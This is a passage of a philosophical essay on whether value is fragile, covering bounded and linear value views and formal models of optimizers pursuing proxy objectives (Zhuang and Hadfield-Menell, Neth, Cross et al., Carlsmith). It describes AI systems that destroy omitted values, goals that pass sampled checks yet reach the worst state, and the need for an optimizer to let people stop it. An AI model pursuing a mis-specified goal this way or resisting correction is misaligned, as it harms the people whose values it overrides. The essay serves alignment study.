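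Size and efficiency could therefore make most futures much worse than the best one without supporting Yudkowsky's claim that value collapses when one ingredient is lost. If value adds up across 20 billion equally good galaxies, losing one galaxy removes only a 20-billionth of the total. If one use of resources is a hundred times better than the others, we still don't know whether it would become nearly worthless without friendship or variety.

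Linear views also have a drawback. They imply that a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia confined to our solar system. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that this seems fanatical, and they consider it a reason to take bounded views seriously. On a bounded view, no world, however large, can have more than some fixed amount of value.

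If the limit applies to the whole universe, it probably makes little practical difference. The universe may contain vast numbers of other civilisations, so ours could change the total only slightly, and a curve is almost straight over such a small range. Avoiding the linear conclusion requires a fairly low limit on the difference that humanity makes.

### When evils count separately

With such a limit, a great deal depends on whether we add up goods and evils separately or subtract the evils first. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe both methods without choosing a particular curve. A simple curve of the right shape for the separate method gives

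V = G/(1 + G) − B/(1 + B),

where G is the amount of good and B the amount of evil. One unit of G is the good in a common-sense utopia around one star, and one unit of B is an equal amount of evil. Common-sense utopia then has a value of 1/2, and the upper limit is 1.

If a civilisation fills every reachable galaxy with good things, the first term is almost exactly 1. But one star system's worth of evil subtracts 1/2, so the future is no better than common-sense utopia. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that one star system is roughly one part in 10^22 of the available resources. On this curve, nineteen such star systems would leave only 5% of the value. Adding more good can't compensate for the evil, because the first term is already so close to its limit.

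Here value collapses even though the upper limit makes the goods substitutes, not complements. If freedom from serious evil counts as an ingredient, it is a critical one. But the result is very hard to accept, because a universe of flourishing people with nineteen miserable star systems among 10^22 would be no better than a 5% chance of the perfect universe and a 95% chance of extinction.

If we subtract the evils first, the formula becomes

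V = (G − B)/(1 + G − B),

for futures in which good outweighs evil. A civilisation could then devote a tenth of the universe to evils and still come very close to the limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill agree that this view is probably not fussy, but they think it has serious problems. A million galaxies of good and a million of evil cancel out exactly, so adding one common-sense utopia around a single star would take the total from 0 to 1/2. It seems absurd that such a tiny change could turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly-great one.

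They also object that if value has no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible future can outweigh a large chance of a wonderful one, so the view may favour extinction. These are strong objections to the formula, but people who find common-sense utopia nearly ideal may be more confident of that judgement than of any rule for adding up value across galaxies.

As an alternative, one reader of Moorhouse and MacAskill's online summary, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), suggested multiplying people's average wellbeing by a number that rises more and more slowly as the population grows. An extra happy star system then hardly changes the average, so the sudden jump disappears. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this kind, and that it avoids the jump but still has other problems, including the apparent preference for extinction. This view also treats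 value as a product, but if the population factor levels off early, a modest number of happy people is enough for a near-best future, so multiplying doesn't by itself make a view fussy.

### What could anyone gain?

Another reader of the summary objected that extreme fragility undermines the case for trying to improve the future. If value depends on many multiplied factors, any realistic improvement would still leave most of them wrong, and the future would still be almost worthless compared with the best. Raising its value from a ten-billionth to a billionth of the maximum is a tenfold gain, but it matters far less than protecting a future that was already on course to go well.

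MacAskill replied that the objection works if there are a hundred factors, but perhaps not if there are five. A calculation supports this. If five factors are all at 0.5, raising one of them to 1 doubles the value from 0.03 to 0.06. With a hundred factors at 0.5, the same improvement also doubles the value, but the result is still less than a trillionth of a trillionth of the maximum.

He added that we could concentrate on futures where all but one of the factors have already gone right. Raising the last of five factors from 0.5 to 1 adds half the maximum value. Or we could improve many factors together. Raising all five from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplies the value by about 2.5. These replies answer the objection for small numbers of factors, but they are hard to reconcile with the long catalogue of flaws, because the more of those flaws are real factors, the less anyone can achieve by fixing one.

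The reader also thought we should care most about futures in which success doesn't require getting so many things right. MacAskill agreed for cases where success is easy because people come to share the correct values and act on them. He disagreed for cases where it is easy only because the correct moral view is undemanding, since the best future on an undemanding view may have less at stake than the best future on a demanding one.

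In the essay's example, someone gives equal credence to three moral views, which value common-sense utopia at 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8 of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, so common-sense utopia seems mostly-great. But this averaging assumes that the best future matters equally on all three views. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject that assumption because it would have strange effects. When astronomers discovered in the 1920s that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought, the best future on an unlimited view became vastly better. Anyone who kept fixing that future's value at 1 would then have had to give the view far less weight in decisions about the same familiar goods. Moorhouse and MacAskill tentatively conclude that unlimited views should have more influence than equal averaging gives them, though they call such comparisons very thorny.

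In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, a question-and-answer session from April 2026, Moorhouse warned against a different misreading of the scale. A future with only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value could still be vastly better than the world today, though it may sound barren, and all the joy, freedom and discovery in it would be real. The futures Yudkowsky imagines, by contrast, are supposed to contain almost nothing worth having.

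One participant in the thread questioned whether we should aim for the best future. Because the series gives reasons to doubt that humanity will reach it, the participant preferred to improve society's ability to move towards better conditions, and to settle for a very good future that is stable and easier to reach. The product model partly supports this approach, because raising any factor by a tenth raises the value by a tenth, however far we are from the maximum. But on a linear view, a society that settled permanently for one solar system would give up nearly all the value it could have achieved, even if life there kept getting better.

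## Can value collapse without holism when an optimizer pursues the wrong goal?

In the comparisons so far, an ingredient was missing from the world. Leaving one out of a powerful optimizer's goal may be more dangerous. An optimizer is anything that pushes the world towards the highest possible score on some goal. A company, a government or an AI system could use up whatever its goal omits to get more of what the goal includes. Such a goal is called a proxy objective because it stands in for what people value, but it omits part of that or gives part of it the wrong weight.

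Value can collapse without holism. Even if value is a plain sum of separate goods, an optimizer pursuing the wrong goal can eliminate nearly all of it. But leaving one good out of an otherwise accurate goal is not enough to cause this. The omitted good must also supply nearly all the value or be able to turn bad enough to cancel the rest, or the goal must be wrong about other goods too.

### Why an omitted good falls to its minimum

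*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a human who has to act through a powerful robot. The state of the world is a list of amounts, one for each attribute the human cares about. The human's utility, U, and a cost function, C, both rise with every attribute. Only states with a cost of at most zero are feasible, so once resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a lower bound. The human can describe only some of the attributes to the robot, which maximises a proxy utility based on those alone.

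Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the robot's goal is at its lower bound. Suppose the goal includes music but not friendship, and some friendship remains at the end. The robot could reduce friendship slightly without changing its score, then use the freed resources to make a little more music, which would raise its score. So this state can't be the one that maximises its score.

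The proof doesn't use U, so the theorem holds whether value is a sum, a product or anything else. For the same reason, the theorem doesn't show how much value is lost, if any. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth 2026), a philosophical critique of the model, describes a harmless omission. Two features, x and y, can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the goal mentions only y. A unit of y adds twice as much utility as a unit of x, so a robot that maximises y also maximises true utility.

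The theorem depends on the assumption that every attribute uses up some resources. If people with friends write better music, a robot built to maximise music would keep as much friendship as was needed for the music. Neth quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wrote that a system with an incomplete objective "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and "often" seems to describe the real world better than "always".

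### What one omission costs when values add

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the danger with a system that recommends content online. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four amounts, and their squares can total at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, but its goal includes only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point. The same thing eventually happens whichever two attributes the goal includes.

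Value can fall below its starting point without collapsing. Suppose the goal is the sum of revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero. The best possible state has 5 of each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. The system ends up with about 7.07 each of revenue and engagement and none of the other two, for a total of 14.1. It therefore keeps 71% of the achievable value, although its goal omits two of the four attributes that matter.

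The loss is much smaller when the goal omits one good out of many. Suppose value is the sum of ten goods, their squares again add up to at most 100, and none can go below zero. In the best future each good is at about 3.16, for a total of 31.6. If the goal counts only nine of the goods, each of those rises to 3.33 and the tenth falls to zero. The total is then 30, or 95% of the best. Deleting the tenth good from the best future without changing the others would have left 90%, so the optimizer makes up for about half of the loss by moving the freed resources to the other nine.

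If value is the product of the ten goods, the same final state is worth nothing. The table shows both cases and what happens if some of the omitted good survives, perhaps because it is useful for something else.

| Surviving amount of the omitted good, compared with the best future | Retained share if value is the sum | Retained share if value is the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 0% |
| 1% | 95% | 1.6% |
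| 10% | 96% | 16% |
| 50% | 99% | 72% |

In each row, both columns have the same optimizer and final state, so the difference between them is due entirely to holism.

The result for sums doesn't depend on the squares. Let V be the value of the best feasible future, M the part of it that comes from the goods in the optimizer's goal, and k the part that comes from the omitted good, so V = M + k. Suppose the goal is the true sum of the goods it includes. The optimizer could bring about the best feasible future, so it will end up with at least M from those goods. If the value of the omitted good can't fall below f, then

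value of the final state ≥ M + f = V − (k − f).

In words: the loss is at most the distance that the omitted good can fall.

If the omitted good can't become worse than nothing, f is zero and the loss is at most k. The optimizer then does no more damage than deleting that good from the best future would. At most one omission can cause a near-total collapse, because two goods can't each supply 95% of a sum with no negative terms. So if values add, no good can become worse than nothing, and the goal is otherwise accurate, Yudkowsky's thesis fails for goals as well as for worlds.

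Omitting one ingredient can still be disastrous if, for example, every unit of resources produces a hundred times as much value when used for friendship as for anything else. But the best future would then contain only friendship, so omitting music instead would lose no value.

### When the omitted good can turn bad

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is about worlds in which an omitted attribute can fall a very long way. It uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness. This requires that, for every level of utility, the states that have at least that much utility and that the cost function allows, ignoring the lower bounds, form a closed set that doesn't extend forever in any direction. So if we keep changing the world in any one direction, eventually either the cost function rules it out or its utility falls below the chosen level.

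The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if optimization can lower utility as far as we like. That is, utility will end up at or below any level we choose, whichever attributes the goal omits, if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough.

This result doesn't require holism. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a set of conditions that guarantee Compactness. One is that utility is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum of terms that each depend on one attribute. Another is that the utility gained per unit of resources used shrinks towards zero as an attribute grows. The optimizer then keeps giving up large amounts of what its goal omits for smaller and smaller gains in what it includes.

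Neth gives a simple additive example with two features, which we can call happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and the constraint is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20.

Each further unit of happiness takes twice as many resources as the one before. The best state has equal amounts, x, of happiness and beauty, so 2^x = 10 and x = 3.32, for a total of 6.64. If the goal is happiness alone and beauty can't go below zero, beauty ends at zero and 2^x = 19, where x is now the amount of happiness. The total is then 4.25, or 64% of the best.

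We can extend Neth's example by changing the lower bound on beauty. Negative beauty is ugliness, which offsets the value of happiness, and a total value of zero is equal to the value of extinction.

| Lower bound on beauty | Happiness at the end | Total | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 90% |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 64% |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 | 35% |
| −4 | 4.32 | 0.32 | 5% |
| −6 | 4.32 | −1.68 | Worse than nothing |

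When beauty falls from 0 to −4, happiness rises by only 0.07. The optimizer gives up nearly 58 units of beauty for each unit of happiness because even the worst trade raises its score. Value has collapsed even though it is a simple sum and the loss of one good has not made any other less valuable.

But this isn't the kind of loss that the fragility thesis describes. The happiness is still there and still worth 4.32. The total is close to zero because ugliness cancels the happiness, whereas a world with neither beauty nor ugliness would keep 64% of the value. This is again the additive world with a large evil in it, but the example also shows how the evil might get there.

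Some goods can fall below zero when an optimizer's goal omits them. Pleasure can turn into pain, and sympathy into cruelty. Factory farming may be a real example, since farms cut costs by letting animals' lives become bad, not just neutral. But Yudkowsky's three futures lack variety, contact with reality and consciousness respectively. A world can't have less than no variety or less than no consciousness, and it's hard to see what less than no contact with reality would be. So if values add, the fact that some goods can fall below zero doesn't explain why losing any of these three would leave nothing of value.

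The example of recommended content has a related problem. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it meets the conditions of their main theorem, but their model requires resource use to rise with every attribute. The example squares each attribute, so resource use rises again as an attribute falls below zero. A well-being score of −3 uses as much of the budget as a score of 3. The system therefore gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero, and utility can't become arbitrarily low, whereas it could under a constraint like Neth's.

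### Harmful, but how harmful?

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain why proxies fail. It is too weak because it implies harm only if the lower bounds are low enough. Suppose the world in the happiness example starts with 2 units of each feature, and beauty can't go below zero. Compactness holds, but maximising happiness raises the total from 4 to 4.25 because the lower bound limits how much beauty can be lost.

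Compactness is too strong a condition because it excludes every utility function with a limit to how bad things can get. If no state is worse than some level, the set of feasible states at or above that level includes every feasible state, even those with unlimited ugliness, so the set is unbounded and not compact. But proxies can fail even if there is a worst possible outcome. Neth illustrates this by passing the total through an S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1. The best state is still the one with 3.32 of each feature, and maximising happiness alone still fails to reach it.

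Neth proposes two replacements. One, Minimal Balance, requires that in every feasible state with the highest true utility, some feature missing from the goal is above its minimum. The optimizer pushes every missing feature to its minimum, so it can't reach any of these states. Neth motivates the condition by comparing the features to people bargaining over a fixed stock of resources, where a good agreement would give something to at least one person who lacks a representative.

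Actual Balance compares the result with the present instead. It requires that some omitted feature is now above its minimum, and that every feasible state with this feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. If both are true, an optimizer that keeps going will eventually make things worse than they are today. In the happiness example, Actual Balance holds if we start with 3 units of each feature, since 6 is more than 4.25, but fails if we start with 2.

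Neth's example of a research department makes Actual Balance easy to believe. A department that rewards only the number of publications might produce somewhat less significant papers and still be better off overall. But if its papers became as insignificant as possible, no number of them would make up for the loss.

Both conditions better explain why proxy objectives do harm, but neither can establish a near-total collapse. Neth proves that Actual Balance still holds under any change of scale that preserves the order of states, and that Minimal Balance still holds under any change that preserves the best ones. Neth considers this an advantage, because people can accept the conditions without believing in exact quantities of value. But the share of value retained depends on the scale. Minimal Balance holds on both the original scale and the S-shaped one, yet if a state with no happiness or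 beauty counts as zero, maximising happiness alone keeps 64% of the value on the first and 97% on the second.

Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the best achievable utility minus the utility the proxy produces, and actual proxy loss as present utility minus the utility the proxy produces. In the happiness example, with beauty again unable to go below zero, the ideal loss is 2.40. The actual loss is 1.75 if we start with 3 units of each feature. If we start with 2, it is −0.25, which is a small gain. The ideal loss is also the most utility we should give up to find and maximise true utility instead. Unlike the balance conditions, both measures need a scale with a fixed unit, and expressing the ideal loss as a share also requires a zero point.

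### Every ingredient, but the wrong weights

The goals considered so far each omit something that matters. Neth calls them subset proxies and points out that a goal might instead include everything that matters but combine it wrongly. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study such goals, which they call tradeoff proxies, in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. A tradeoff proxy rises with every attribute that people value, but may trade one attribute for another at a different rate than people would.

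For example, people might value 2a + b while the optimizer maximises a + 2b. If a and b share a fixed budget, a + b ≤ 10, the best state has 10 units of a and is worth 20. The optimizer chooses 10 units of b, which people value at 10, so half the value is lost. If the limit applies to the squares instead, a² + b² ≤ 100, the optimizer chooses a mixture of a and b that retains 80% of the best achievable value.

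Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic at a given level if expected human value always ends up at or below that level as the optimizer's power grows without limit. Their theorem assumes that the set of feasible states is bounded and that human value is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute. A state is Pareto-optimal if we can't increase any attribute without reducing another. They prove that a tradeoff proxy catastrophic at a given level exists if and only if some Pareto-optimal state is worth no more than that level.

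They show how to construct a goal that is maximized at any given Pareto-optimal state, including the one people like least. In one example, an AI system runs a restaurant and has learned to value both the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. Some goals that increase with both would still lead it to give up all customer satisfaction for a few more meals.

The theorem applies to additive value too. In the example of ten goods whose squares add up to at most 100, the worst Pareto-optimal state puts everything into one good. Its total is 10, compared with 31.6 for the best state, so a goal that tracks all ten goods could lose 68% of the value. With n equally important goods, the worst case retains 1/√n of the value, or 5% when there are 400. Value can therefore collapse without holism, even if the goal omits nothing and no good turns bad. But if the limit is instead that the goods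 themselves add up to at most 100, every Pareto-optimal state has the same total, and a goal that tracks all ten goods loses nothing, however it trades them off.

If value is the product of the ten goods, putting everything into one good makes the total value zero. The theorem doesn't quite cover this case, because the product isn't strictly increasing when some goods are at zero. For example, when there is no friendship, more music adds no value. Counting negative amounts as zero in the product and adding a very small multiple of the sum makes value strictly increasing, and the worst Pareto-optimal state is still worth almost nothing.

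Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that catastrophic proxies exist, not that they are likely. This caveat matters because a modest error in the weights usually causes a modest loss. Suppose the limit again applies to the squares, and the optimizer maximises a weighted sum of the ten goods but gives friendship too little weight.

| Weight on friendship, compared with each other good | Retained share if value is the sum | Retained share if value is the product |
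|---|---|---|
| Half | 99% | 74% |
| A tenth | 96% | 17% |
| A thirtieth | 95% | about 6% |

Even if value is a product, this kind of error causes near-total collapse only when the goal gives friendship less than about 3% of the weight it should have. To estimate how likely that is, we would need to know which mistakes a process for setting goals tends to make. Cross and colleagues consider the assumption that simpler goals are more likely, but note that the answer would then depend heavily on how we measure simplicity.

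They also study a test that compares the optimizer's values with human values at randomly sampled states of the world. However strict the test is, some goals pass it and still lead to the worst possible state. To construct one, they start with human values and add a very thin spike that gives the worst state the highest score. A random sample will almost certainly miss the spike, but a powerful enough optimizer will find it. This construction works for every continuous measure of value on a bounded scale, additive or not. It shows how dangerous a wrong goal can be, but it doesn't show that any ingredient is critical, because the goal has something added rather than missing.

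A blog summary by Cross, *When is Unlimited Optimization Catastrophic?*, mentions a stricter test that does exclude the most severe cases. Suppose the optimizer's score differs from true value by at most d in every state. The best state then scores at least its true value minus d, and the state the optimizer chooses scores at least as much. The chosen state's true value is at most d below its score, so the total loss is at most 2d. Cross doubts that anybody could guarantee such close agreement everywhere, since a small local change is enough to break it.

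### Claims about value and claims about optimization

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) defines value fragility as a relation between two agents with slightly different values. It holds if a future optimized very intensely for one agent's values would, by default, be worth little by the other's standards. This claim rests on assumptions about both value and optimization, whereas the claim that an ingredient is critical is about value alone.

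A critical ingredient is neither necessary nor sufficient for value to collapse when an optimizer pursues the wrong goal. If value is the sum of 400 goods, no single good is critical, but an optimizer with badly wrong weights could still destroy 95% of the value. If value is the product of ten goods, all ten are critical, yet nothing is lost when an optimizer maximises their unweighted sum under a limit on the sum of their squares, because the same state maximises both the sum and the product.

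Carlsmith notes that if having slightly different values is a symmetric relation, value fragility should apply in both directions. The examples here suggest the loss can be greater in one direction than the other. Suppose Anna values the product of ten goods and Ben values the product of all of them except friendship. With the same limit on squares, Ben's best future contains no friendship and is worth nothing to Anna, but Anna's best future is worth about 62% of the maximum to Ben, because she spends only a tenth of the resources on something he doesn't value.

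Carlsmith also gives examples of values that aren't fragile. An agent that wants at least one paperclip will be satisfied by a universe that another agent has filled with them. People who care mainly about preventing suffering may find a universe of paperclips, staples or rocks quite acceptable. He thinks fragility may be fairly easy to avoid if the optimizer cares somewhat about how things go by other agents' standards, especially if those agents need few resources to be satisfied.

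In his earlier essay on atheism, Carlsmith says the closest thing he has seen to a formal argument for fragility is "extremal Goodhart", a version of the idea that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. Within a familiar range of options, the true goal and a slightly wrong one may rise and fall together. A powerful optimizer searches a much larger range, where the two may no longer be correlated. The state that scores highest on the wrong goal would then be no better, on average, than a random state, and a random arrangement of matter is probably worthless.

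He says that this argument needs a fuller account of when and why the connection breaks down. The sum of ten goods shows that it doesn't always break down. If a goal includes nine of them correctly and the tenth can't become worse than nothing, the final state keeps 95% of the value, however powerful the optimizer is. The nine goods make up most of the value, rather than merely being correlated with it in familiar conditions. A defender of the argument has to say how the real case differs, and holism is one possible answer.

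Carlsmith separates two further claims about the real world. The first is that agents with slightly different psychologies would end up with different values even after careful reflection. His best guess is that the extreme form of this claim is false, since he expects small variations on the same person to reach the same values in many cases. The second is that sophisticated agents with advanced technology will optimize as intensely as the argument requires. He doubts that we should take this for granted, because some agents may not try to maximize a single quantity or want ever more resources.

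Neth's happiness example shows how much the intensity of optimization can matter. The world starts with 2 units each of happiness and beauty. The optimizer can use spare resources to raise happiness to 4 without reducing beauty, which takes the total from 4 to 6, or 90% of the best possible total. After that, it has to sacrifice beauty to raise happiness further. If it continues until beauty reaches −4, it gains only another 0.32 units of happiness and loses nearly all of the total value.

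Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two ways to avoid the harmful part of this process. If the robot has to leave every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is also a gain in true utility. In the example, the robot would stop at 6. Alternatively, the human can keep changing the goal to favour whichever attribute currently adds the most utility per unit of resources. Here that is always the scarcer attribute, so the human would switch the goal to beauty soon after happiness rose above 2, then back to happiness once beauty overtook it, and so on. The human can reach the best state by combining the two methods.

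Neth objects that these methods require people to measure the things they found too difficult to measure when they chose a proxy. A less demanding approach is to stop the optimizer when things start to get worse. But people would have to notice in time, which is hard if they can't measure what they are losing or if the damage appears only later. The optimizer would also have to let them stop it.
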